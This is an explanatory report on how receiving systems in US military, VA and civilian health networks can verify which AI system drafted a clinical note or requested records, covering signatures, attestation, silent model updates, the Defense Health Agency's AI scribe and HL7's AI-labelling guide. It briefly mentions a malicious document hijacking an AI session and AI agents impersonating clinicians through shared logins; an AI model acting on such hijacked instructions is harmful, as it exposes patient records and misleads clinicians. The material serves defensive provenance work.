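# Verifying the identity of AI systems and the origin of their output in military health networks

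## What a receiving system needs to know about an AI system

Military hospitals, veterans' hospitals and civilian clinics in the United States exchange patient records over shared computer networks. For most of those networks' history, people wrote the notes, and people or simple scheduled programs requested them. Now language models also draft clinical notes from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients, and AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as querying a database, can fetch records on their own. The receiving hospital has to establish what sent a message and what wrote it. Some methods for doing this are decades old, and others are still drafts.

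In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a sailor who left the Navy last month arrives with chest pain at a civilian emergency department in Ohio. The hospital's computer receives a summary of the sailor's last military clinic visit, drafted by a language model. A minute later, a care-coordination program requests the emergency department's notes and two years of prescriptions. No person typed either message. The hospital's computer is the receiving system, which is the computer system that gets data, or a request for data, and must decide whether to trust it. The requester is the care-coordination program, along with the organisation responsible for it.

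A receiving system needs to know who is requesting the records and which model produced the summary. It also needs to know whether the words in the summary came from the sailor, an older note, or a doctor's correction, or were made up by the model.

Answering any one of these questions leaves the other two open. If the hospital confirms beyond doubt that a request came from a Navy clinic in San Diego, it still does not know which model the clinic runs. If it learns the exact version of the model, it still does not know who sent the request, because thousands of organisations may run that version. It also does not know where each statement came from, since the same model can copy a penicillin allergy faithfully from a pharmacy record in one line and make one up in the next. A sentence-by-sentence history of the text would distinguish the copied allergy from the invented one, but it would not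 establish whether the program asking for prescriptions has any right to them. Computer security terminology already makes part of this distinction. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an entry for *source authentication*, which covers assurance about the source of information and lists identity authentication as a different term for comparison.

### The networks

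The Defense Health Agency runs the US military's hospitals and clinics, which keep their records in MHS GENESIS, the Military Health System's electronic health record. The agency's parent, the Department of Defense, now also uses the name Department of War. Official pages carry both names, and an older announcement on the department's website, *Federal Electronic Health Record Connects With More Community Partners*, still uses the old one. In August 2025, Stephen Ferrara, then acting assistant secretary of war for health affairs, told a conference that MHS GENESIS lets a service member's record follow them from basic training to the battlefield and home, and "soon to the VA", according to the Military Health System's *Harnessing the power of AI governance for warfighter readiness*. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is moving to the shared federal record a few hospitals at a time. Its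 *Veterans First* page lists thirteen sites in Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan, Indiana and Alaska that have switched since January 2025, but most VA hospitals have not yet done so.

Hospitals that do not share a record have to exchange data. In early November 2026, the Defense and Veterans Affairs departments joined TEFCA, the national framework under which health information networks exchange records. TEFCA reaches more than 110,000 clinical sites, according to *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care* (Pennic, 2026). The Indian Health Service had joined in 2024 (Federal News Network, *DoD and VA join forces to increase electronic health information security*, 2026), and by June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) had announced that a billion records had been exchanged. About a week after the two departments joined, Oracle (2026) announced that both had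 begun participating in its own health information network. Medics on ships, in aircraft and at aid posts also make records, often without a working connection, and those records reach the network hours or days after the event.

### Signing a note and checking it

Authentication verifies that a party is who it says it is. NIST's definition covers a user, a process or a device, so it applies to software as well as people. Authorisation comes next and determines what an authenticated party may see or do. For example, a hospital can authenticate a pharmacy chain's program and still refuse it access to psychiatric notes.

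The digital signature is the basic tool for checking who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. For example, a military clinic wants to send the Ohio hospital the line "Morphine 10 mg, given 14:13". The clinic first computes a hash, a short value that changes if the message changes. A simplified hash could add up the numbers in the message, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. Here, 10, 14 and 13 add up to 37, which leaves a remainder of 4.

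Next the clinic signs the hash with its private key, a number that it keeps secret. In this toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, the private key is 7. The clinic raises the hash, 4, to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature, and the clinic sends it with the note. The hospital has the matching public key, the numbers 3 and 33, which anybody may know. It raises 16 to the third power, gets 4,096, and divides by 33, which leaves 4. Then it computes the hash of the note that arrived, also gets 4, and accepts the note. If someone had changed 10 mg to 1 mg on the way, the hospital's hash would have been 28 and the check would have failed.

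These numbers are too small to sign anything securely. Anyone can work out the private key from 3 and 33, and plenty of other notes have a hash of 4. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, and a real hash function makes it practically impossible to find a second note with the same hash, but the steps are the same. NIST's *digital signature* entry describes a hash function followed by a signature function, which together provide evidence of origin, evidence that the data is unaltered, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. They do not provide confidentiality, so anyone who intercepts the morphine note can read it.

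The hospital also needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the clinic and not to an impostor. A certificate provides that reason. It is a statement, signed by a trusted authority, that binds a public key to a named party. IEEE's reference page *Digital signatures* describes the usual arrangement, in which certificate authorities issue certificates that anyone can check.

The certificate lets the hospital verify that the holder of the clinic's key signed that exact line, but not whether a nurse or a language model wrote it. The clinic's software would sign an invented dose the same way it signs a real one.

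Attestation is signed evidence about what software or model is running on a machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, divides the work among three parties. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a machine that is not known to be in a good state. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign such evidence for an AI model.

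Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and who or what changed it. NIST's *provenance* entry includes a short definition, metadata about the origin or source of specified data, and a longer one that adds the history of changes. For the sailor's summary, a good provenance record would list the audio of the appointment, the transcript, the model's draft and the doctor's edits. A signature can protect that list from later tampering, but the receiving system still depends on whoever kept the list to have made accurate entries.

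### Why "which AI?" has no short answer

The clinic would probably give a product name if asked which AI wrote the sailor's summary. That name covers at least six things, each of which can change while the name on the screen stays the same.

| Layer | What it is | How it changes under the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The tool that the clinician opens | The seller moves it to a different model |
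| Vendor | The company that sells or runs it | Another company buys the firm or takes over the hosting |
| Model version | The release that the product calls | A general name starts pointing to a newer release |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that make one model differ from another | More training alters them, or a host stores them at lower precision |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation | The operator rewrites a line |
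| Running copy | One session on one machine | A malicious document hijacks that session and no other |

Model identity, in the strict sense, means the version together with its weights and settings. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether an outsider can establish it by scoring nine companies that sell access to models through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but none gave an outsider a way to confirm that the model answering a call is the one described in the company's published safety tests. The model name returned with each reply is the provider's own assertion. One name in the sample, "deepseek-chat", stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

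The same weights can also behave differently from one host to another. Abraham and Bucknall found OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b running in a compressed number format at Together AI and at an undisclosed precision at Groq. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface lacks. The host Replicate labels every deployment with a hash of its contents, so a customer can record the hash and call the identical version later. This suggests that the obstacle to identifying a deployment is partly habit, though the customer still relies on Replicate to run the file that matches the hash.

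One rater did the scoring and a colleague audited the evidence. The scores cover only public information. A defence department with a large contract can demand more, but the Ohio hospital has no contract with the clinic's model supplier, so it can see only what the public sees.

The standard advice to programmers is to call a dated version of a model. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in software built on language models, recommends "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" over "gpt-4o" because weights, prompts and safety filters can all change without the shorter name changing. A dated version may also change, though the evidence here is a single case. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which the researchers ran eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect they were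 measuring appeared in every run in May and in none in June. They concluded that a silent model update was the only plausible explanation. The reversal is hard to put down to chance, but their explanation is less certain, because a change to a filter or a hidden instruction might have the same result and an outsider cannot tell which of these happened.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for identifying each running copy of an AI system, which they call an instance. Knowing that a plane is a Boeing 747 is useful, they noted, but its tail number leads to that plane's maintenance history. Similarly, an investigator may need to know which session went wrong, since two sessions of one system can behave differently after different instructions or an attack. Chan and colleagues also pointed out that a plain name in a request is not enough, because any attacker can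 type it.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds delegation, the authority that a person or organisation has passed to the software, which the six layers leave out. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung object that current credentials authenticate "the container" but do not check the model, its instructions or its next action. They describe one proposal that writes a hash of the model's weights into its identity document, so that changing the weights voids the old identity. This would not catch a hijacked session, in which the weights are unchanged.

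### Four ways it goes wrong

- Impersonation: a program signs in with a nurse's password, and the hospital's log shows the nurse opening four hundred charts overnight.
- A swapped model: a hospital tests its AI scribe in March, the vendor moves it to a cheaper model in June, and allergies start to go missing from the notes.
- Altered content: a program that converts notes between formats drops a decimal point, and 0.5 mg arrives as 5 mg.
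- A false stated purpose: a company says that it needs records to treat a patient, then passes them to someone with no part in the patient's care.

An AI agent can impersonate a person without a skilled attacker if that person gives it their login. The receiving system then authenticates the agent as the person. *Back to the Future*, a NIST post about AI agents and identity, describes this as a common pattern and names health information sharing as an area where the lost accountability matters most. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. Few organisations do this yet. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures in which 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities and 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys.

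Signatures detect altered content fairly well, provided that the clinic signs before the alteration occurs. If a converter drops the decimal point from a dose and then signs the result, the signature on the wrong dose will still be valid. Attestation is meant to detect when one model has been substituted for another.

These checks cannot detect a false purpose, because the requester's identity is genuine and the message is intact. To catch it, someone has to check facts outside the message, such as whether the patient ever had an appointment. This is a real risk. A headline on Healthcare Dive's *Interoperability* page reports that GuardDog Telehealth admitted to improper record sharing in a court case involving Epic, a large maker of health record software.

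### What a wrong or leaked record costs

For the patient, the most obvious harm is treatment based on false information, such as a drug given despite an allergy that the summary left out, or withheld because of an allergy that the model added by mistake. The error can spread, since the next hospital's software may use the bad note to write its own. But a receiving system that rejects everything it cannot verify also causes harm. Pennic lists what happens when records fail to arrive, including repeated tests, slower disability claims and missing information when doctors check a patient's medicines in an emergency. The sailor with chest pain is better off with a summary of uncertain authorship than with none, as long as the doctor can see that its authorship is uncertain.

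Medical records matter more for service members than for most patients because they help decide who may fly, dive or deploy. An error can ground a healthy pilot or clear an unfit one. Commanders also use the data in bulk, and Susan Orsega, who chairs the council that oversees digital policy for the Military Health System, has called health data "a readiness tool". A foreign intelligence service could use the same data. A series of vaccinations at one base may hint at where a unit is going, and a record of a psychiatric diagnosis or a gambling problem can help a recruiter target a service member.

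Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that state-backed hacking groups, among them the China-linked Silk Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, have made poorly governed machine credentials a main route into critical infrastructure. An AI agent with standing access to thousands of patient charts holds the same sort of credential, although the finding is not about military clinics.

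## The AI-drafted clinic note in the US military health record

The sailor in Ohio is a made-up example, but the Defense Health Agency has deployed software that writes such notes in its hospitals and clinics around the world. The agency calls the tool the Clinical AI Agent, and its doctors tend to call it ambient listening or an AI scribe. A clinician has to start the recording and approve the draft, so the tool does little on its own despite being called an agent.

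### From four hospitals to all of them

The Defense Health Agency tried the tool from 31 October to 11 December 2025 at Madigan Army Medical Center in Washington State, the naval medical centers at Camp Lejeune and Portsmouth, and Wilford Hall Ambulatory Surgical Center in San Antonio. It offered the tool to about 400 clinicians, but its account of the pilot does not include how many accepted or how many notes they produced. According to *Ambient Listening*, the agency's official page for the programme, staff judged the results using a brief survey, town halls and site visits, and called the feedback "overwhelmingly positive". This is evidence that people liked the tool, but the agency does not describe anyone checking the drafts against the recordings.

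The wider rollout began in February 2026. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Rolls Out AI Medical Scribe in Clinical Care*, Col. Tara Conner, the agency's chief health informatics officer, has since described the tool as available across the whole agency. Its potential reach is large because the drafts go into MHS GENESIS, which had more than 197,200 users at 3,890 locations when its supplier, Oracle (2024), announced that every fixed military hospital and clinic was using it.

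The scribe is one of many AI projects. The agency's first annual report on AI covers more than 400 projects, from clinical care to administration (Dille, 2026, *Defense Health Agency reports widespread AI adoption*). In January 2024, a different Pentagon health office counted just over 120 across military medicine, including some for reading radiology images or studying genomes. The two offices may have counted differently, so the figures do not give a growth rate.

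The scribe's maker is harder to identify because the agency's programme page does not name a vendor or model. Oracle is the likely maker, since it supplies the record system and sells Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent, but the agency's pages on the tool do not confirm this. Even if they did, the model version would still be unknown. Oracle's documentation for a related product, the Oracle Chart Review Agent, includes the manufacturer's address but not the name of the underlying model.

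### The path of one note

Suppose the sailor's last military appointment was at Portsmouth, for a sore knee. The doctor asks about allergies, and the sailor says, "None, but my brother gets hives from penicillin."

The doctor has asked for consent and started the recording. Lt. Col. Matthew Royall, a pediatric gastroenterologist who works on the agency's clinic software, said that a provider can pause at any time and return later to add information such as new lab results. The recording may therefore omit part of the visit and include speech from after the patient has left. If the sailor had refused consent, the doctor would have written the note without the tool. Providers also do this when the software fails to produce a note, which a psychiatric nurse practitioner at Walter Reed, the military's hospital outside Washington, said happens occasionally. A hospital that receives a note from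 Portsmouth therefore cannot tell from the clinic's name and the date whether software drafted it.

Next the software turns the speech into text and sorts the medical details into a draft (Minnie, 2026, *Ambient listening aims to improve care experience for patients and providers*). One model may do both jobs, or a speech-recognition model may pass its transcript to a language model. The agency does not identify the model or models. In this case the transcript is perfect, but the draft wrongly lists "Allergies: penicillin (hives)". Nobody has vouched for that line yet. Anyone with the transcript could quickly see that the error arose in drafting rather than in speech recognition, but without the transcript it is hard to tell. Errors are even harder to trace in longer hospital stays. Oracle advertises a version for wards and emergency departments that combines several clinical events and conversations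 into a single draft, so a line about an allergy might come from any of them.

In the Defense Health Agency's *DefenHealth Network Central rolls out ambient listening technology* (2026), Saniah Fatemi, who ran the rollout, said the draft arrives directly in the health record, where the provider must review it before signing. Conner described approval as coming before the text becomes part of the record. The accounts may differ only in wording, but the difference matters because a record system that stored the unsigned draft could later compare it with the signed note.

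The doctor changes "left knee" to "right knee", adds a sentence about physical therapy and overlooks the allergy. If the scribe is Oracle's, the doctor may also have dictated a few words, because Oracle lets clinicians dictate into any text field. The finished note could then mix sentences a model composed, sentences the doctor spoke and a model transcribed, and sentences the doctor typed, all of which look alike on the screen.

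The doctor then signs the note, which here means approving it in the record system. This differs from the cryptographic signing of the morphine note in the previous section, although a system could do both at once. By signing, the doctor vouches for every line, including the one about penicillin.

The signed note becomes a permanent part of MHS GENESIS. The sailor could catch the mistake by reading the note in the patient portal. Otherwise the mistake stays in the record, possibly for longer than the surrounding software is in use. The Pentagon office that manages the record system installed 21 upgrades to it in fiscal 2025, according to Defense Healthcare Management Systems' *DHMS FY2025 Year in Review* (2026). The office also moved old data to a new platform, which allowed the department to shut down seven of its nine main older record systems. If the only record of which model drafted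 a note is in a system's internal log, somebody has to remember to move that log too when the system is replaced.

After leaving the Navy, the sailor registers with Veterans Affairs. A VA hospital that already uses the shared federal record can open the original Portsmouth note. A hospital still on the older system receives a copy, which may include the text and the signer's name but not the internal history. The VA doctor reads from the chart, "I see you're allergic to penicillin," and the sailor, who is thinking about the knee, does not object. The VA's own scribe drafts a second note from this conversation, listing the same allergy, and a second doctor signs it. The chart now contains two signed notes that appear to confirm each other.

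The sailor finally goes to the civilian emergency department with the chest pain, and the department obtains the records through TEFCA or another exchange. Such requests are routine. Partner health systems have sent the VA 95 million queries under one of its data-sharing programmes, according to *How the country's largest health system is scaling ambient AI at speed*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review. If the hospital has Oracle's Chart Review Agent, a doctor can ask it whether the patient has ever had a rash from penicillin, a question Oracle gives as an example. The product answers with links to its sources in the record. Here the links would correctly lead to two signed notes, but no further back. The pain turns out to be pneumonia, and the doctor prescribes a second-choice antibiotic instead of penicillin.

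### What remains after the visit

By then the system has deleted the recording that could have been used to correct the error. Kathleen Bybel, a family physician at Carl R. Darnall Army Medical Center in Texas, told Minnie that nobody can download or save the recordings and that the system removes them after seven days. The Defense Health Agency republished the article on its site in April 2026, which gives the figure some official standing. At Walter Reed, the internist Elizabeth Berbano tells patients that she will edit the note at the end of the visit "and the recording will be deleted", which suggests that deletion happens sooner there, though she may just be simplifying. The Department of Veterans Affairs keeps recordings for 30 days, according to its *Minneapolis VA Healthcare System introduces new AI technology*.

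The public pages on the military tool do not show whether the agency keeps the transcript, the unsigned draft, the doctor's changes or the model's version number. Civilian practice suggests that the transcript, at least, is not kept. Most US hospitals, and perhaps all, delete the scribe's transcript once the note is final, according to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence is thin because it comes from conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, and hospitals have not published their policies. Hospitals reportedly delete transcripts because a patient's lawyer could demand them in a malpractice case.

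Deletion also protects patients, since psychiatrists use the tool and a recording of a session can reveal more than the note does. But deleting the recording does not require deleting the version number or the unsigned draft. The version number contains no patient information. The draft is about as sensitive as the note that replaces it, and keeping it would let an investigator see exactly what the doctor changed.

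The agency's pages about the scribe also do not show whether MHS GENESIS marks a signed note as AI-drafted, although a code for this purpose, the AIAST label, exists. The patient learns about the software when the clinician asks for consent. *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that one Navy veteran, Markus Williams, refused when a VA nurse asked. A doctor who reads a note at another hospital was not present when the patient was asked, and without a label may not know that AI drafted it.

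The style of the note may not reveal whether an AI drafted it either. VA clinicians want drafts that sound like them, and Richard Kynion, who leads the rollout in the VA's California, Nevada and Hawaii region, asked for notes "in my voice". The request is sensible, since clinicians have to sign the notes, but the better a vendor meets it, the less an outside reader can tell from the prose who or what wrote it.

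### What the signature settles

The agency, in Royall's account, and Oracle, in its announcements, both say the provider is still responsible for reviewing and signing the note. The signature indicates that the provider has read and adopted the text, but it does not necessarily establish where the text came from.

That holds only if the doctor's review reliably catches the model's errors, and the public evidence on this is poor. In the Defense Health Agency's *AI Scribe technology for medical professionals reduces notetaking* (2026), Berbano called her drafts "about 90 percent accurate" and reported changing only minor things. Her figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and she is hardly typical, as she was one of the hospital's top three users out of 228 providers. Taken literally, the figure would mean that four statements in a forty-statement draft need changing, so a careful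 doctor who caught three would still sign a note with one error.

Even a low error rate can also produce many faulty notes. Abridge, one of the VA's scribe suppliers, expected to record its 400,000th VA visit by late June 2026. If 1% of signed notes kept a mistake, there would be 4,000 faulty notes in about six months. That rate is an assumption. Neither department's public account of its scribe includes a measured error rate or the share of each draft that clinicians rewrite.

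Defence officials had some reason to look for errors before the pilot. In late 2024 the Pentagon's health affairs and AI offices ran an exercise in which more than 200 participants, including clinicians and health care analysts, tested three popular language models as summarisers of clinical notes and as medical chatbots. The participants produced over 800 findings of possible bias or vulnerability, according to the Defense Health Agency. This total cannot be converted into an error rate, because the participants were looking for failures and the agency's account does not include the number of attempts. Summarising an existing note is also a different task from drafting one from a conversation.

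The VA comes closer to a proper check. Chuck Ritter, who manages Abridge's work with the department, said a national team audits a sample of notes for quality and clinicians can rate each draft or send comments. He also said the company was "consistently ranked number one", but gave no scores. To catch an error like the brother's penicillin, the auditors would have to compare the note with the audio, and at a hospital with Minneapolis's rule they would have 30 days to do it.

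Counting the doctor's edits would help, but a low count could mean either that the draft was good or that the doctor read it in a hurry. Stephen Edstrom, a psychiatrist at Wilford Hall, used to need 30 to 45 minutes to write up a first appointment and now needs five to ten. Much of the time saved must be typing, but it is impossible to tell from the times alone whether he also checks less closely than he did when he composed each sentence himself. His colleague Peter Easter, a pediatrician, found that the tool did not always save time but did make his notes more complete.

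Hospitals can reasonably reply that the signer is legally responsible whatever tool produced the words. Doctors signed notes typed by human scribes and transcriptionists long before language models, and the next hospital rarely asked who had typed which line. This may be enough when one note harms one patient, because a named person had the duty to check the note and can be asked what happened.

The doctor's signature shows who is legally responsible for the sailor's note, but it is much less useful when the fault lies in the model. Suppose a vendor discovers that a release it ran for three weeks in June tended to assign relatives' allergies to the patient. The hospitals would need a list of the notes that release drafted. They could not compile it from signatures, because the same doctors also signed notes drafted by other releases and notes they wrote themselves. A single release may draft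 notes for thousands of doctors, whereas a careless human scribe affects only the few who work with that scribe. To find the other patients with the same error, the hospitals would need a record of which model version drafted each note.

The legal reply has a second weakness. If hospitals delete transcripts because they fear malpractice suits, then the liability that makes the signature meaningful also gives them a reason to destroy the best evidence for checking what was signed. Deletion can also hurt doctors, because a physician who wrote down exactly what a patient said has no way to show it after the seventh day.

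A signed note gives a receiving system good evidence that an identifiable clinician accepted the text, weaker evidence that the clinician observed what the text describes, and no evidence of which model wrote it.

### Several models in one chart

The two departments share a record system, but each manages its own scribe deployment and vendors, Conner told GovCIO Media & Research. The VA invited scribe companies to demonstrate their products at its innovation center in Orlando and picked two, Abridge and Knowtex, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech*.

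The number may grow because the VA's new scribe contract, worth up to $775.72 million over five years, is open to several competing vendors, and medical centers and regional networks place their own orders (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). Two VA hospitals in the same state could therefore use different scribes. Abridge already works in more than 75 VA medical centers, on both the department's older record system and the federal one, so readers can't tell which scribe drafted a note from the record system that holds it.

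Even the vendor's name only loosely identifies the model that drafted a note. Ritter explained that Abridge's scientists and the VA's contract team use clinicians' feedback to retune how the models generate notes. An Abridge note from February and one from August may therefore come from different models. Without a stored version number, an investigator would have to match the note's date against the vendor's release history, assuming the vendor kept one and would share it.

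The sailor's chart could thus hold text from the military's scribe, one or two VA scribes and whatever scribe the Ohio hospital uses. The hospital's scribe may be one that already has text in the chart, because Abridge also supplies more than 300 US health systems. If the VA clinic and the Ohio hospital both use Abridge, their notes may agree about the penicillin partly because the same model drafted both, and a doctor reading them would have no way to know.

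## The HL7 standard for labelling AI-made health data

The Ohio doctor read two signed notes that listed a penicillin allergy and could not see that software had drafted both. HL7, which writes widely used standards for health data, is working on a way to mark such text. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide for hospitals and software companies that want to show when AI has produced or changed a piece of data. FHIR is HL7's standard format and web interface for exchanging health data. It splits a chart into small records called resources. A resource might hold a single allergy, lab result or procedure, in named fields that software can read.

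The guide has two levels. At the first, the sender puts the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", at the top of the resource as a label. At the second, the sender adds a separate Provenance resource, which can list the model, its instructions, the data it worked from and the person who checked the result.

HL7 also defines two roles. The Transparency Creator, in this case the Portsmouth clinic's system, must label every resource that AI influenced and may add Provenance. The Transparency Consumer, the Ohio hospital's system, must be able to recognise the label and may use the Provenance. Because the system only has to recognise the label, a hospital could comply without ever showing it to a doctor.

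Version 1.0.0 was still a working build on 18 November 2026. HL7's *Validation Results for AITransparency* (2026), an automated report on that day's build, includes a request to publish the version as a standard for trial use, which HL7 expects to revise as people gain experience with it. The text was still marked "not an authorized publication". HL7 had put an earlier draft to a ballot of its members in January.

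### The penicillin entry as FHIR data

Suppose the Portsmouth system follows the guide. It stores the mistaken allergy as a separate resource alongside the note. The fragments below are invented and shortened. Real ones would also include the address of the official list that defines each code.

```json
{
  "resourceType": "AllergyIntolerance",
  "id": "penicillin-1",
  "meta": {
    "security": [{
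      "code": "AIAST",
      "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted"
    }]
  },
  "patient": { "reference": "Patient/sailor" },
  "code": { "text": "Penicillin" },
  "reaction": [{ "manifestation": [{ "text": "Hives" }] }]
}
```

The label is in the `meta` block, which is in the same place in every kind of resource. The Ohio hospital's software can therefore find it without a second query or knowing how an allergy record differs from a lab result. The hospital learns from the label only that AI had some part in this entry, not which AI, how much of the entry it wrote, or whether a doctor looked at it.

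A sender can also label individual fields. In one of HL7's examples, AI wrote only the conclusion of a diagnostic report, and the sender labels both the conclusion and the report. This works when the data is already in separate fields. The text of a clinic note is usually sent as one block, so one label would cover both the doctor's corrected "right knee" and the model's invented allergy.

The Provenance record has the details that the label lacks:

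```json
{
  "resourceType": "Provenance",
  "target": [{ "reference": "AllergyIntolerance/penicillin-1" }],
  "occurredDateTime": "2026-06-09T09:20:00Z",
  "recorded": "2026-06-09T09:31:00Z",
  "reason": [{ "coding": [{ "code": "AIAST" }] }],
  "agent": [
    { "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "author" }] },
      "who": { "reference": "Device/scribe-4-2" } },
    { "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "verifier" }] },
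      "who": { "reference": "Practitioner/portsmouth-doctor" } }
  ],
  "entity": [
    { "role": "source",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/visit-transcript" } },
    { "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/scribe-prompt" } },
    { "role": "derivation",
      "what": { "reference": "DocumentReference/scribe-model-card" } }
  ]
}
```

The first `agent` entry points to a third resource, which describes the model. FHIR has no separate type of resource for AI systems, so HL7 uses Device, the type that also covers medical equipment:

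```json
{
  "resourceType": "Device",
  "id": "scribe-4-2",
  "type": { "coding": [{ "code": "Artificial-Intelligence" }] },
  "manufacturer": "Example Scribe Company",
  "deviceName": [{ "name": "Example Scribe", "type": "user-friendly-name" }],
  "version": [{ "value": "4.2" }]
}
```

The pattern follows HL7's *Provenance AI full lorem ipsum*, a sample record in which an AI system is the author of a care plan and of part of a lab result, and a clinician is the verifier.

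| Field | What the Ohio hospital learns from it |
|---|---|
| `target` | Which data the record describes, here the penicillin entry |
| `occurredDateTime`, `recorded` | When the model did the work, and when the system logged it |
| `reason` | That this record concerns AI, so a search can separate it from other Provenance records |
| `agent` (author) | Which AI system drafted the entry |
| `agent` (verifier) | Which person checked it |
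| `entity` (transcript) | Which data the model worked from |
| `entity` (prompt) | Which instructions the model received |
| `entity` (model card) | Where to find a general description of the model, such as who made it and what data they trained it on |
| Device `manufacturer`, `version` | Who makes the product and which release ran |

Two of these fields are less useful than they seem in the sailor's case. The record lists the doctor as the verifier of an allergy that the doctor overlooked, because the clinic's system would presumably fill in that field when the doctor signed the note. The link to the transcript may also not work for the Ohio doctor, if the hospital deletes transcripts once notes are final.

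The model card uses one of two outside formats, from either the model-sharing site Hugging Face or the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. HL7 does not prefer either. Together, the Device, prompt and model-card records can cover the product, vendor, version and system prompt, which are four of the six layers that can change under one product name. HL7 lists no dedicated Device field for a hash of the weights or for the session that drafted the entry.

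Provenance is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the vendor finds that release 4.2 tended to record relatives' allergies as the patient's own, Portsmouth can query its own server with `GET /Provenance?agent=Device/scribe-4-2` to get every Provenance record that lists that release as an agent. Each record points to an entry that someone should check. HL7 describes this search as a main use of the guide and stresses that a match does not mean the entry is wrong. A label alone cannot identify which entries involved release 4.2 because every AI system gets the same code.

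Even when the sender records Provenance, the search covers only one server, so the Ohio hospital has to search its own copies. The search also depends on the clinic creating a new Device entry each time the vendor changes the model or its prompt. If the vendor retunes its scribe every month and the clinic keeps one Device entry all year, the search returns the whole year's notes.

The record above also treats the scribe as a single model, although a scribe may use one model to transcribe speech and another to write the draft. HL7 leaves chains of models out of the guide. At an online meeting in August, Gino Canessa of Microsoft said that each AI step would need its own Provenance, according to the summary in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026). Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the German company cognovis, already does this. His system saves the transcript separately, with a label for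 dictated text and its own Provenance, before a language model works on it.

### From recommendation to requirement

In a mid-2026 draft, HL7 strongly recommended using the label together with Provenance but let a sender use Provenance alone. HL7 explained that labels "may have adverse effects" in some uses, but gave no example.

At the August meeting, John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security working group and helped write the guide, argued for a compulsory label. He said that without one, a receiving system is "always probing for Provenance". A hospital that imports 300 resources for one patient would have to check each one separately, often finding nothing. He added that a system that does need the details is probably a special case. Moehrke reported that almost all replies in the group's online discussion favoured requiring the label.

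HL7 changed the rule after the ballot, and its list of changes includes a decision that the AIAST label "is required always". The November text makes the label mandatory on any resource that AI influenced, even if AI wrote only one field. It leaves Provenance optional unless a hospital's policy, a regulation or another guide requires it, so a receiving system may not treat missing Provenance as evidence that no AI was involved.

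In the same round of changes, HL7 removed a set of experimental codes that the mid-2026 draft had included to add context that AIAST lacks. As a result, the label that every sender must now use has no companion code to show, for example, that a clinician has reviewed an AI-generated draft. HL7 did add a way to record a confidence level for an AI inference.

The November requirements do not include the warning about adverse effects, but the worry that a label could do harm is reasonable. HL7's own use cases describe software that recommends medicines and ignores any data AI has influenced. That would be right for the sailor, whose recorded penicillin allergy is false, but if a doctor let the scribe draft the entry for a patient who really is allergic, the software would ignore the allergy and might recommend penicillin.

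Overuse could also make the label useless. HL7 defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that handles health data in a way that might later affect confidence in the data. If most notes from military clinics carry the same label, a civilian doctor will learn little from seeing it and may stop checking for it.

These problems are a fairly good argument for requiring more than the label, though they do little to justify hiding AI involvement. A hospital might sensibly want its software to ignore only the AI-drafted allergy entries that no person has checked. The hospital cannot write that rule with AIAST alone, because the verifier's name is in the optional record.

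### What the label proves

HL7 describes these labels as "declarative statements made by the producing system" and puts the detection of AI outside the guide's scope. The Ohio hospital can read what Portsmouth's system declared, but the guide gives it no way to check whether the declaration is true.

A label is fairly good evidence that AI was involved, since a clinic has little to gain by falsely crediting its work to software. A missing label is much weaker evidence that AI was not involved, because the sender may not follow the guide or a program may have dropped the label on the way. HL7 calls checking the label "the definitive method" of finding AI involvement, but this applies to data that conforms to the guide, and a recipient cannot tell from an unlabelled allergy record whether its sender conforms. The sender's system may also fail to label AI text that it cannot distinguish from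 the doctor's own, such as a paragraph pasted into the note from a chatbot on another screen.

The label also doesn't show whether the data is right. HL7's guide includes an example in which AI reads a PDF lab report and turns it into FHIR. The automated check in November found that the AI-made entry pairs a code for the mass of a substance in blood with a percentage, so either the code or the unit is wrong. A routine check on units caught the mistake and would have done so without a label.

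### Signing the record

A digital signature makes the sender's statement harder to alter or deny. HL7's *StructureDefinition AI Provenance*, the field-by-field definition from the January ballot, has an optional field described as "Signature on target". Portsmouth's system would sign the allergy resource the same way as the morphine note and put the signature in this field, so the Ohio hospital could check who sent the entry and whether anyone had changed it.

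That signature covers the target (the allergy entry) but not the Provenance record, which contains the model's name. Someone could therefore replace "scribe-4-2" with another model's name without invalidating the signature. To protect the name, Portsmouth would have to sign the Provenance record as well.

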